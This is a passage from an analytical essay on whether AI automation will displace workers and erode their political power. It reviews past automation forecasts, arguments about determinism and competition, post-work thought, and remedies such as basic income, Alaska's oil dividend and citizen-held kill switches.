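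President Johnson's commission on automation disagreed with this view in its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). Unemployment was 3.8% when the report came out, as the blog Conversable Economist (2014) notes, and later fell to 3.4% as the Vietnam War raised demand. The committee had mistaken a weak economy for a lasting loss of jobs.

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted in 1983, again without a deadline, that labor would become steadily less important in production, as horses had. American unemployment was above 10% when he wrote, and Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) points out that the rate has since been 5.5% or lower for long periods. Inequality did grow, as he had also warned. His detailed modeling was more cautious than his comparison with horses. He and Duchin concluded in 1986 that automation need not cause dramatic unemployment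 by 2000, partly because making the computers would require workers.

Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer on technology, went further in *The End of Work* (1995). He argued that software was eliminating jobs in farming, manufacturing and services at once, and that new jobs for highly educated people would be too few to make up for them. He considered more than 90 million of America's 124 million jobs potentially vulnerable and expected a "near-workerless world", though he set no firm date. The United States has since added more than 35 million jobs.

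The most quoted recent figure is from a 2013 study by Frey and Osborne, two Oxford researchers, who put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation, "perhaps" within a decade or two. They and other experts rated 70 occupations by hand, and a statistical model then rated 702 occupations based on the skills each requires. The study estimated what machines could do if, as the NZ Herald put it, cost weren't a factor, but many people misread it as a prediction that 47% of workers would lose their jobs.

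Researchers at the OECD used the same starting data but allowed for differences between jobs with the same title. One bookkeeper, for example, may enter figures all day while another mostly advises clients. They estimated 14% across 32 countries. Frey told the New Statesman that the researchers had not published enough data to show that such differences explained the gap between the estimates.

Ten years later, Frey and Osborne reassessed their work in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They noted that they had rated journalists, scientists and software engineers as low risk, and that AI could now write essays and produce images. They now thought remote work was more exposed and face-to-face work more valuable. But according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, they also expected AI's errors to keep people involved in most work,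 and expected creative workers to suffer more from competition and lower pay than from replacement. Their original estimate runs until about 2033, so the 47% figure could still prove too low as a measure of what machines can do.

### Why the work did not run out

New technology created work that the forecasters had not imagined. The consulting firm McKinsey, cited by The American Interest, estimates that the personal computer created about 16 million more American jobs than it destroyed, mostly outside the technology industry. Its examples include call center operators.

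Cheaper goods also sold in larger quantities. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* cites research by the economist James Bessen, who found that the number of jobs in an industry often rises and then falls as it automates. Suppose a loom halves the labor needed for a yard of cloth. If people buy three times as much cloth, the industry needs 50% more workers. Once people have most of the clothes they want, the next halving might raise sales by only 20%, and the industry would need 40% fewer workers. Total employment held up because people spent the money they saved on other things, which also took labor to produce.

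Firms adopted machines more slowly than forecasters expected. The 1966 commission surveyed 36 major industries and thought 16 unlikely to automate at all in the next decade. General Motors began using an industrial robot in 1961, but most manufacturers saw little reason to buy an expensive, unproven machine while labor was plentiful.

Political action also helped. Unions and factory laws shortened the working week, which spread the work among more people. Governments extended schooling, paid pensions and, after the Second World War, spent money in recessions to keep people employed. Any fair account of why the pessimists were wrong should include these measures, because some pessimists had called for them. Leontief, for example, wanted shorter hours and more public income support, so a good response to his warning would have made it look mistaken.

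### Benanav on slow growth

Aaron Benanav, a left-wing American social theorist, argues in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020) that even recent weakness in demand for labor has little to do with automation. He blames slow economic growth. Drawing on Robert Brenner, he argues that as more countries built factories to supply the same world markets, they ended up with too much capacity, which lowered profits and discouraged investment. Services could not replace manufacturing as the source of growth because their productivity rises slowly. Since most people can't afford to stay unemployed, he says, the usual result is insecure and badly paid work.

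The argument relies on the fact that job growth roughly equals output growth minus growth in output per worker. If factory output grows by 6% a year and output per worker by 5%, jobs grow by 1%. If the two rates fall to 1% and 2.5%, jobs shrink by 1.5% a year. Output per worker is then growing half as fast as before, but workers lose jobs because output growth has slowed even more.

This account fits the decades after 1973 fairly well. If automation had been speeding up, output per worker should have grown faster, but in most rich countries it grew more slowly. However, Benanav's test could miss some displacement, because employers can replace workers without raising productivity much, as Acemoglu and Restrepo found for the automation of well-paid jobs.

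Benanav's theory also explains why automation might stay slow, since badly paid workers cost less than many machines. A Marxist could use it to argue that the problem described in the AI disempowerment argument comes from capitalism rather than technology. But the theory explains the effects of machines that did some jobs, and it sets no limit on what later machines could do. In late 2026, American output per hour was growing only slightly faster than its long-run average, so Benanav's test does not yet point to AI. A long period of growth well above that average while employment fell would be strong evidence against his explanation.

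### What happened to the horses

Leontief compared workers to horses in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) and more fully in a 1983 chapter, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces. He argued that believing a displaced worker must find a job in another industry is as mistaken as believing that horses displaced by tractors must have found other work. In his view, lower wages only delay displacement, just as smaller oat rations could have kept horses on farms a little longer.

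Suppose a tractor does the work of ten horses for $5 a day. A horse's work is then worth at most 50 cents a day, and if its feed costs 60 cents, the farmer sells the horse, even though it can pull a plow as well as ever. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960.

For most of the nineteenth century, though, machines had increased the demand for horses. Railways replaced them on long journeys but needed them to cart goods to and from stations. A prediction in 1850 that steam would make horses useless would have seemed wrong for half a century. Engines then became small enough to move a cart or pull a plow, and little work remained that horses did better.

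Horses could not own the tractors that replaced them or vote against their use. Leontief imagined that if horses could vote, they would have gotten Congress to keep them at pasture at public expense. He also described an Iowa farm family that became richer as machines took over its work, because the family owned the machines. The Conversable Economist post objects that about nine tenths of that family's neighbors left farming over the same period. They could leave because there were jobs in other industries. If every industry had automated at once, people without land or machines would have had no other jobs to move to and would have had to rely on their votes.

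### What two centuries of failure prove

The economist Kenneth Rogoff, writing for Project Syndicate, points out that two hundred years of innovation have produced no sharply rising trend in unemployment. This is the best evidence against panic, but it fits two explanations equally well. Market economies may always find a use for people, or they may do so only while there is work that machines can't do, or can't do cheaply enough. Machines left plenty of work to people over those two hundred years, so both explanations predict the same record, and one more failed forecast doesn't make either more likely than the other.

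Skeptics can reply that pessimists have long said machines were about to take over the work left to humans, so the claim that machines can now do mental work is not new. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who studied automatic control, warned in 1950 that machines would replace office workers as well as manual ones, and Leontief made the same point about computers.

The reply is a good reason to distrust predicted dates. It is less convincing about current AI, because the machines of 1983 mostly followed fixed instructions. Leontief thought any worker who followed specific instructions could in principle be replaced. He exempted only "creative imagination", which he thought science needed to advance. AI has since solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

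### Why forecasts of AI and of jobs can err in opposite directions

Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake, underestimating how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected AI to reach 32% on a hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the typical AI researcher expected it to take until about 2054 for AI to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on world events, underestimated progress the most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

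The record is worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), where only one of five settled predictions came true. But the site collects the most prominent predictions and grades them by their deadlines. One that failed was the prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so that forecast was premature but not unreasonable.

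Most forecasters also correctly told Todd's panel or others to expect no large effect on employment or national output by now. The table separates the two kinds of forecast. It includes Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, who wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Simon did not expect mass unemployment, and in 1966 he dismissed automation as a bogeyman.

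| Forecast | What machines could do | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| Keynes, 1930 | About right on output | Hours fell much less than expected |
| Ad Hoc Committee, 1964 | Far too optimistic | Overestimated job losses |
| Simon, 1965 | Far too optimistic | Right that jobs would remain |
| Rifkin, 1995 | Too optimistic | Overestimated job losses |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Too cautious about writing and programming | Did not forecast job losses |
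| Most AI forecasters, 2025 | Too cautious | About right so far |

Job losses depend on how much work AI can do and how much of that work employers give it. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be able to do 30% of work and employers to use it for 20% of that, which would replace 6% of work. If AI can do 60% of work but employers use it for only 5% of that, it replaces 3%. The forecaster has then predicted half of AI's actual capability but twice its actual effect on work. Employers may be slow to adopt AI because they need to reorganize, check its output or satisfy regulators, which could delay job losses for years without preventing them.

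Job losses can also lag behind capability when the last task in a job still needs a person. Suppose a report involves ten tasks that take an hour each, and AI learns to do nine of them. A worker can now finish ten reports in the ten hours that one report used to take. If customers want ten times as many reports, nobody loses a job. When AI learns the tenth task, the firm no longer needs any of its workers, even though employment there had not fallen until then.

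## Whether technology and competition fix the outcome

When AI can do every task in a job, the employer still has to decide whether to dismiss the worker. Critics accuse both Marxists and AI safety writers of treating that decision and its consequences as inevitable. They call this technological determinism, the view that technology largely fixes how society develops, whatever people choose.

People use "technological determinism" for three separate claims: that technology follows its own logic and changes society by itself, that competition forces everyone to adopt whatever works, and that adopting a technology can lead to only one kind of society. The second can be true without the third. For example, competition forced nearly every army to adopt the rifle, but both republics and empires used it.

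### Mills and fetters

Marx's most determinist sentence is in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), where he wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. This is poor history, because many medieval lords preferred water-mills, which they could make their tenants pay to use. In the fourteenth century the abbot of St Albans in England confiscated his tenants' hand-mills and paved a floor with the stones. His power over the tenants determined which kind of mill they used.

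Marx put the idea more carefully in the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859). He argued that relations of production, meaning who owns and controls what, suit a certain stage in the development of the productive forces. When the forces outgrow the relations, the relations become "fetters" and a period of social revolution begins.

The Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this theory in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He argued that productive forces, which include workers' skills and knowledge as well as machines, tend to grow because people face scarcity and are clever enough to find ways to reduce it. He also argued that a society has its particular relations of production because they help those forces grow. Cohen compared this to saying that birds have hollow bones because such bones help them fly. In his account, capitalism can speed up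 technological development even though the level of technology explains why capitalism exists. Cohen expected a classless society once production yielded a massive surplus.

Biologists can explain the bones by natural selection, but critics complained that Cohen had no equivalent mechanism. Brenner's evidence on the Black Death is also a problem for Cohen, since similar farming methods went with freer peasants in western Europe and serfdom in the east. Andrew Levine and Erik Olin Wright also objected, in *Rationality and Class Struggle* (1980), that people who would gain from new relations of production may lack the power to bring them about. This objection is especially serious if AI can do most work, because Cohen's classless society would become possible when machines were most productive, which is when AI safety writers expect workers to have the least power.

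In *Marx and the Machine*, MacKenzie finds nearly the opposite of Cohen's argument in Marx. In *Capital*, employers first gather hand workers under one roof and divide up their tasks, and only later introduce machinery. MacKenzie concludes that social relations shape machines, as Noble tried to show for machine tools. On this reading, Marx did not think technology changes society by itself. But his shirtmakers still had to copy their competitor's machine, and in *The Communist Manifesto* he and Engels called the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the workers "equally inevitable".

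Later Marxists disagreed about whether a method designed to control workers could also serve them. According to *Technology and Socialist Strategy*, an essay in the socialist magazine Jacobin, Lenin called Taylorism enslavement by the machine in 1914, but he expected workers to use its principles once they controlled the economy. After the revolution the Bolsheviks hired American efficiency experts, but the country was too poor and chaotic to apply the system thoroughly, so the attempt did not settle the question.

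### Competition between firms and states

The political scientist Allan Dafoe offers a mechanism for the AI argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). People can often choose how to use a technology in one place for a while, but over longer periods military and economic competition tends to eliminate groups that chose less effective methods or make them copy their rivals. A study of one workplace may therefore find much more choice than a history of several centuries.

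Lancashire's cotton industry may be an example of competition undermining workers' control over production. The minders of its self-acting spinning mules kept their jobs and authority for decades, and many mills kept their mules after foreign competitors had adopted ring spinning. Between the two world wars the industry lost most of its export trade, though historians disagree about how much the mules contributed. *Technology and Socialist Strategy* describes the same difficulty for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical American union that encouraged its members to work less efficiently. If they succeeded too well, their employer would lose business to firms that controlled workers more tightly.

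Morgan MacInnes and colleagues extend the argument to governments in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). Kulveit and colleagues quote their claim that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people. Even a technology that looks beneficial can make people worse off if it gives unequal societies an advantage over more equal ones. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect that people who yield to pressure to replace humans will eventually displace those who resist it. They warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose citizens have the least power.

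The argument works better for firms than for states. A firm that charges more than its competitors can go bankrupt within a year, but a country that grows slowly normally survives. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size, and one limits AI and grows 2% a year while the other grows 5%. After 30 years the second economy is 2.4 times as large as the first, but the first has still grown by 81%. The first country's people are in danger only if the second uses its advantage against them. If AI raised the second country's growth to 20% a year, its economy would be about 130 times as large as the first after 30 years, and the first country would have little hope of defending itself.

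Competition can force states to adopt new technologies, but the strength of this pressure also varies, depending partly on politics. *Technological change and the international system*, which examines two centuries of data, finds that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more states. Japan's rulers kept guns under tight control for more than two centuries after 1600, while they had little to fear from rivals at home or abroad. They rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

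### The same premise with a happy ending

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, agree that competition will force general automation, and they welcome it. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can delay the stream but not stop it.

Their evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminum in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency, bureaucracies and a nobility, despite more than 10,000 years of separation from Europe.

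These cases support the view that somebody will invent what has become possible, but not that every society will use it in the same way. The Aztecs also had no iron weapons and did not use wheels for transport. The Spanish, with a great deal of local help, had conquered them by August 1521. The conquest is a better example of military competition than of societies arriving at the same technology.

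Barnett and his co-authors argue that AI that replaces people should outcompete AI that assists them. A vacuum still needs a person to use it in each room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without human cleaners. They expect full automation to bring medical cures, longer lives and great material abundance.

Kulveit and colleagues accept much the same account of competition but expect people to lose control. The difference shows that the kind of society that results from forced adoption also depends on who controls the machines and what they do with the output. The Mechanize essay does not explain why robot owners would share the benefits with people they no longer needed.

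In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit rejects the essay's determinism. He concedes that humanity is poorly coordinated now, but he thinks this could change and that a civilization able to act intentionally could choose which of the possible technologies to pursue. His own argument is therefore that competition leads to disempowerment unless people learn to coordinate. A Marxist could say something similar, but the way to avoid that outcome would be for workers to overthrow capitalism.

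### Slow and contested adoption

Jedlička still finds the gradual scenarios too deterministic, because they extend technical trends and leave out the ways society might redirect them. People act on what they believe about AI even when those beliefs are wrong, just as frightened depositors can ruin a sound bank. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on AI, in conflict with "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or autonomy. He also suggests that the expectation of superhuman systems could lead people to change the course of AI before any such systems exist, a break he calls a "social singularity".

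Early choices can also be hard to undo. Jedlička cites the Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a conflict over the width of Britain's railway tracks. But the choice of gauge had little effect on who owned the railways or how they treated their workers. The other processes he describes could matter much more, though he does not say when they would outweigh competition. He accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt. His criticism is therefore a reason to think a smooth decline less likely, but it does not show that people would end up with more power.

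Grigera doubts that employers can use AI to end workers' resistance. Drawing on Wright, Silver and a group of labor researchers in Jena, Germany, he looks at how technology rearranges class power and where it gives workers new leverage. The assembly line, for example, let a few well-placed workers stop a whole plant. Workers can gain such leverage as long as production still needs some of them, so Grigera's objection is strong for partial automation but much weaker for an economy that needs no workers.

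Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to change the economy. Organizations need time to find uses for AI, reorganize their work and manage the risks. Factories took about 40 years to get large gains from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people to move into jobs directing and checking AI.

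They have been more accurate about adoption than about AI's capabilities. Their electricity example supports the idea of a long delay, but factories did eventually electrify, so the example does not show that people can avoid adoption altogether. Workers who expect to lose leverage could still use the decades of delay to win legal rights, as voters did in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, although those rights would need protection later.

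### Choosing machines that need people

Acemoglu and Johnson accept that firms compete but deny that competition determines which technologies exist. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that engineers can design machines to replace workers or to make them more useful, and that prices, laws and the ambitions of powerful people influence the choice. They criticize the American tax system for taxing labor at about 25% but equipment and software at about 5%.

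Suppose a person costs $40 an hour before tax and a machine that does the same work costs $45. If the government taxes labor at 25% and the machine at 5%, the employer pays $50 for the person and $47.25 for the machine, so it chooses the machine. If the government taxed both at 10%, the person would cost $44 and the machine $49.50, and the employer would keep the person. But if the machine cost only $5 before tax, then even with no tax on labor, the government would have to tax the machine at more than 700% to make the person cheaper.

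Policy can sometimes change prices. Governments in Germany, China and elsewhere supported solar power when it was much more expensive than coal, and the price of panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s. Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects the Mechanize essay on similar grounds, arguing that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. Solar power is good evidence for this, but panels only had to become cheaper than coal, whereas AI that assists people would have to stay competitive with AI that works without them.

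### Bans and pauses

Barnett and his co-authors argue that people can give up a technology when it offers little immediate advantage or has good substitutes, but not when it offers a large, quick advantage. Most of the following cases fit this pattern.

| Technology | What people gave up | Result of the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Little, since any advantage would take decades | No confirmed case of a cloned person |
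| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Little, once substitutes existed | Almost complete phase-out after a 1987 treaty |
| British industrial machinery | Foreign firms would have given up large profits | Smugglers evaded an export ban, which Britain ended in 1843 |
| Strong encryption | Secure communication, including for business | US restrictions collapsed in the 1990s |
| Nuclear weapons | A large military advantage | Nine countries have them |

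Nuclear weapons are a weaker example than the essay suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Treaties, inspections and alliances helped keep the number down, and South Africa dismantled the weapons it had built, but the strongest powers kept theirs. Even restrictions that eventually fail can delay change. Britain's export ban lasted about 70 years, longer than most people's working lives.

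Like nuclear weapons, the largest AI systems are hard to build in secret, because developers need specialized chips and data centers. An agreement on development could therefore focus on fairly few companies and sites. Keeping human workers necessary would be much harder, because governments would have to restrict what millions of employers do with systems that already exist. *L'Intelligence Artificielle, c'est la Guerre* (2026) argues that society should have a right to refuse a technology entirely, but that capitalism cannot grant this right without challenging its own drive to accumulate.

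In 2026 people inside the AI industry tried to slow development. In July more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

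A small delay could matter more if other companies also delayed. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which one company's credible promise to move carefully leads its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. By early December 2026 it was too soon to tell whether Anthropic's delay would lead its rivals to slow down. Governments had agreed on little. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in November and that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The same month, the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers.

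These moves show that leading developers do not regard the pace of AI as fixed and that at least one will make a small sacrifice to slow down, but not that rivals can keep to a demanding agreement for years. They are also meant mainly to make AI safer, and a safer system could still replace workers. The dockworkers' contract, which bans fully automated equipment until 2030, is a more direct attempt to keep people needed. The dockworkers could win it because the ports could not run without them. The employees who signed the open letter also have influence because their companies need them, but that influence will shrink if AI learns to do their research.

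## Full automation as liberation or as loss of power

The dockworkers struck to keep human labor necessary in the ports. Post-work writers would rather free people from such jobs, and they welcome much of what AI safety writers fear. Both groups describe an economy in which machines do nearly all the work, goods are plentiful and people live on something other than wages. Post-work writers see freedom in this, because nobody would have to obey an employer to eat. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the worst version of this economy to "cattle in an industrial farm".

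Post-work writers see employers' need for labor as the reason most adults spend their best hours doing what somebody else wants, while AI safety writers see it as the reason employers and governments listen to those adults. Both can be right about the same job, since a nurse whose hospital can't run without her has to turn up for the night shift but can also win a raise by threatening not to. The main dispute is whether people could still control the machines, or the state that taxes the machines, once neither depended on their work. Post-work writers assume they could, while AI safety writers doubt it.

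### Who owns the machines in post-work thought

In the *Grundrisse*, Marx measures real wealth by "disposable time", the time people have left after producing what they need. He quotes an anonymous pamphlet of 1821 that calls a nation truly wealthy "when the working day is 6 rather than 12 hours". Under capitalism, Marx argues, employers turn the hours that machines save into more surplus labor, and only "a few" people get free time. He wants workers to take over the machinery and run it together. In the third volume of *Capital*, as Spencer explains, these "associated producers" still do the necessary work, but for fewer hours and in better conditions. Production would therefore still depend on people, which would help them keep control of it.

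The French philosopher André Gorz gave up on this plan. His *Farewell to the Working Class* (1982) told workers to stop seeking power as workers and to win "the power no longer to function as a worker". *Crisis and Utopia* (Granter and Aroles, 2023) describes the group he turned to, a "non-class of non-workers" with temporary jobs, part-time jobs or none. Gorz wanted planned public production of basic goods, with everyone doing a modest share of the work and having the rest of their time free. He later suggested that 1,000 hours a year, or about 22 hours a week for 46 weeks, should count as full-time work and earn a full income. People could also work 3,000 hours over three years, whenever they liked. For a long time he insisted on tying the income to some work, because he thought people have a claim on a society that has a claim on them. This is close to what AI safety writers now say. In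 the 1990s Gorz came to support an unconditional income.

The American political theorist Kathi Weeks attacks the work ethic in *The Problem with Work* (2011). She asks why socialists and feminists so often demand more or better jobs when they could demand less work, and she calls for a basic income and a six-hour day without a cut in pay. A basic income would let people turn down bad jobs and hold out longer in a strike. That is a strong argument in an economy that needs workers, but refusing a job puts no pressure on anyone if nobody wants to hire workers.

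Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams make full automation one of their demands in *Inventing the Future* (2015). They criticize the left for relying on small local protests, and model their strategy on the free-market economists who spent decades after 1947 building think tanks and winning over journalists and politicians. Aaron Bastani, a British journalist, expects solar power, asteroid mining and food grown without animals to make almost everything cheap. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), he prefers free public services to a basic income. The sociologist Mark Featherstone complained in a review that the book lacks a theory of power. His criticism is fair, because making solar power cheap doesn't determine who owns the panels.

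John Danaher, an Irish philosopher, is the most worried of the optimists. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he argues that most jobs are bad for people and that they should be glad to lose them, but that they could become passive if machines also make their decisions. He suggests that people could find purpose in games and virtual worlds, but mostly sets aside who would run the machines these depend on. Paul Mason, another British journalist, argues in The New World's *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism* that information costs almost nothing to copy, so governments should weaken the property rights that keep it expensive. Free software would spread the benefits of AI, but the chips and electricity needed to run it can be privately owned as easily as a cotton mill.

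| Writer | Who would own the machines | Who would bring the change about |
|---|---|---|
| Marx | Workers, in common | The working class, by revolution |
| Gorz | The public, for basic goods | People without secure jobs, and social movements |
| Weeks | Left open | Feminist and anti-work movements |
| Srnicek and Williams | Largely left open | An alliance of parties, unions, media and think tanks |
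| Bastani | Cooperatives and public bodies | Voters who elect a left-wing populist government |
| Danaher | Largely left open | Nobody in particular |
| Mason | Nobody, in the case of information | "Every wing of politics" |

Only Marx relies mainly on people's ability to stop production. The later writers need some other way to make owners give up their machines, and most hope to persuade enough voters.

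### Abundance with private owners

Some AI company leaders promise abundance without a change of ownership. Elon Musk, whose companies build AI models and humanoid robots, predicts that work will become optional and that everyone will receive a "universal high income". *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) lists him among the supporters of a basic income, along with investor Vinod Khosla and AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

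In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed that large American companies hand over 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, to be distributed to every adult, alongside a similar tax on land. If nobody sold their shares, the public would own about 22% of those companies after ten years and half after about 27. Founders and investors would stay in charge for a generation, a long time if AI keeps improving at its present rate. More recently, Altman has suggested giving everyone a portion of an advanced AI system's computing power to use, sell or donate.

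LPE Project's *Beyond Redistribution* objects that technology leaders who champion a basic income leave the state to pay for the damage while they keep the technology, the production and the data. A basic income doesn't require a change in ownership. In an essay reprinted in Angry Bear's *The Right to an Income and the Right to Work* (2018), Gorz pointed out that it had as many supporters on the right as on the left, including the free-market economist Milton Friedman.

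### How redistribution shifts the burden

The AI safety writers' reply applies to Musk's promise and to most of the socialist versions. Suppose a government spends 100 a year and raises 80 of it by taxing what people earn and buy. If enough people stop working, the government soon runs out of money. Machines then take over the work. The government now raises 300 from AI companies and pays 200 of it to its citizens. The citizens are richer than before, but if they stop cooperating, the government loses no revenue, and if it halves their payments, it saves 100.

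Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. People had some influence over the state when it depended on their taxes, but now they depend on its payments, which gives it power over them. Making the economy serve people now requires making the state serve them, and the state is subject to other pressures, including lobbying by the companies that fund it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine add that a government that spends its AI tax revenue on citizens could fall behind a rival that spends its own on more AI.

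In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine worries that society would have less incentive to care about people at all. Equal payments would not solve this, because a government could send everyone the same check and still have no reason to keep sending it. Laine added a note to the essay because many readers had thought the main worry was inequality between people.

Conservatives raise a similar-sounding objection to basic income. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Universal Basic Income Is Still a Bad Idea* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". Andreessen is worried about character, since he thinks people ought to be useful and proud, whereas Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about power and would be just as strong if everyone spent their free time on worthwhile pursuits.

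The reply is most convincing where officials can choose who receives support. A government can easily take a public job or a subsidized apartment away from one critic. If the law grants a payment to every adult, the government can less easily withhold it from particular people, although it can still cut the payment for everyone.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents an oil dividend since 1982. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put part of the oil income into a permanent fund, and a later law set a formula for sharing some of the earnings equally. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, so it has needed its residents' money less than most states do. The dividend lasted anyway, which suggests that a government's need for taxes is not the only thing that protects people. It was so popular that politicians hardly dared change it. When they asked voters in 1999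 whether to spend some of the fund's earnings on government, about 83% said no.

Then the price of oil collapsed. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, cutting each person's payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the formula did not bind the legislature, which decides each year how much to pay. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. Walker, far behind in the polls, gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018. The winner had promised full dividends, but the legislature did not return to the formula. In 2025 each resident got $1,000, the same dollar amount as in 1982, although prices had more than tripled. By then the fund held over $100,000 for every resident.

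Post-work writers can point out that people received income from a resource for more than 40 years without working for it. AI safety writers can point out that angry voters removed a governor and still did not get their money back. Elected legislators spent the savings from the cut to this income on public services, so the cut was hardly tyranny. But they chose it over bringing back an income tax, which would have taken more from the rich, and the cut cost a poor family as much as a wealthy one of the same size.

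Alaska's dividend cut is an easy test for the post-work side, because Alaskans who lost $1,000 still had their wages, and the state still needed people to run its oil fields, schools and police. If the dividend had been their whole income, halving it would have been catastrophic, and they could have fought the cut only with their votes.

### Pensioners

Trammell and Ho think the fear of dependence on the state may be "too fatalistic". Rich countries already make large payments to people whose labor they don't value highly, especially the elderly. They say no law of nature rules out continuing such payments indefinitely. They suggest that wealthy taxpayers enforce taxes on one another, because each one's taxes support a legal system that makes the others pay.

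Britain is a good example of votes counting for more than work. Between 2016 and 2019, the government raised the state pension by about 11% in four annual steps but froze most benefits for working-age people, many of whom had jobs. Pensioners were less useful to employers than working-age people were, but they were much more likely to vote.

From 2010, Greek governments repeatedly cut pensions because foreign lenders demanded it, even though older people were a large part of the electorate. Pensioners could still vote, but the government needed the lenders' money more urgently than the pensioners' approval. A state that relied on a few AI companies for its revenue might be in a similar position, especially if those companies could move their data centers abroad.

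Most pensioners also worked and paid in for decades, which gives them a claim to income that a permanently jobless population would lack. Payments to the elderly show that people can keep an income after they personally stop being useful, but not that everyone could do so at once.

### Acting before the need has gone

Gorz gave up on the old working class partly because Taylorism and automation had reduced the number of skilled workers. Gianinazzi, in *André Gorz Was the Theorist Who Predicted the Revolt Against Meaningless Work*, writes that bosses had depended on these workers' know-how and that the workers could have run the factories themselves. Gorz saw society dividing into the permanently unemployed, an "aristocracy of tenured workers" and a mass of temporary workers between them. The unemployed had strong reasons to want a different society but could not strike for one, while the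 tenured workers, who could still stop production, were fairly comfortable.

Full automation would make this mismatch worse. Suppose AI takes over a tenth of all work every two years. At the start, a general strike stops all production. After ten years it stops about half, or more if the machines still depend on people for some steps, and after 20 years it stops nothing. Over the same period, the share of people's time that could be free grows from very little to nearly all. People would have the most to gain from taking over the machines just when they had lost the strike, their main means of doing so.

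In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine therefore want to keep people economically useful for as long as possible, partly to give voters time to notice what is happening. They fear that a society might recognize that full automation is coming and then go through it within a single election cycle. Srnicek and Williams, by contrast, demand full automation. A post-work movement that took the risk of such a fast transition seriously would try to change who owns the machines before speeding up automation.

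Acting early is also difficult. In 2026 most people with leverage still have jobs, and it is much harder to persuade them to strike over a loss that may come in ten years than to strike for a raise. Hollywood writers and dockworkers did strike over future losses, but they were protecting their own trades. No union has yet won a share in AI companies for the general public.

If people missed that chance, they would have to rely on votes, quarrels among the owners, or officials and engineers who refuse orders. Trammell and Ho consider a stranger possibility, in which each citizen owns some machinery along with a "kill switch" that can shut it down. If ten million people each controlled a ten-millionth of a country's computing power, one person could do very little, but three million acting together could stop 30% of it. This would restore the power to strike, but people would still have to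 do the hard work of organizing. The switches would also tempt hackers, a danger Trammell and Ho partly recognize when they warn of "immense risks". And people would need enough power to get the switches installed.

### Comparing the remedies

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give people over the machines as well as the income. A basic income gives the least, because citizens can influence the companies only through the laws their government passes. A public wealth fund gives somewhat more, because the state can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever the company moves. Shares that people own themselves give more still, because people can exercise their control without going through the state. The table adds three remedies that work differently.

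| Remedy | What people would have | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | A payment, and a vote on its size | The government cuts it |
| Public wealth fund | A payment from shares held by the state | Legislators spend the earnings on something else |
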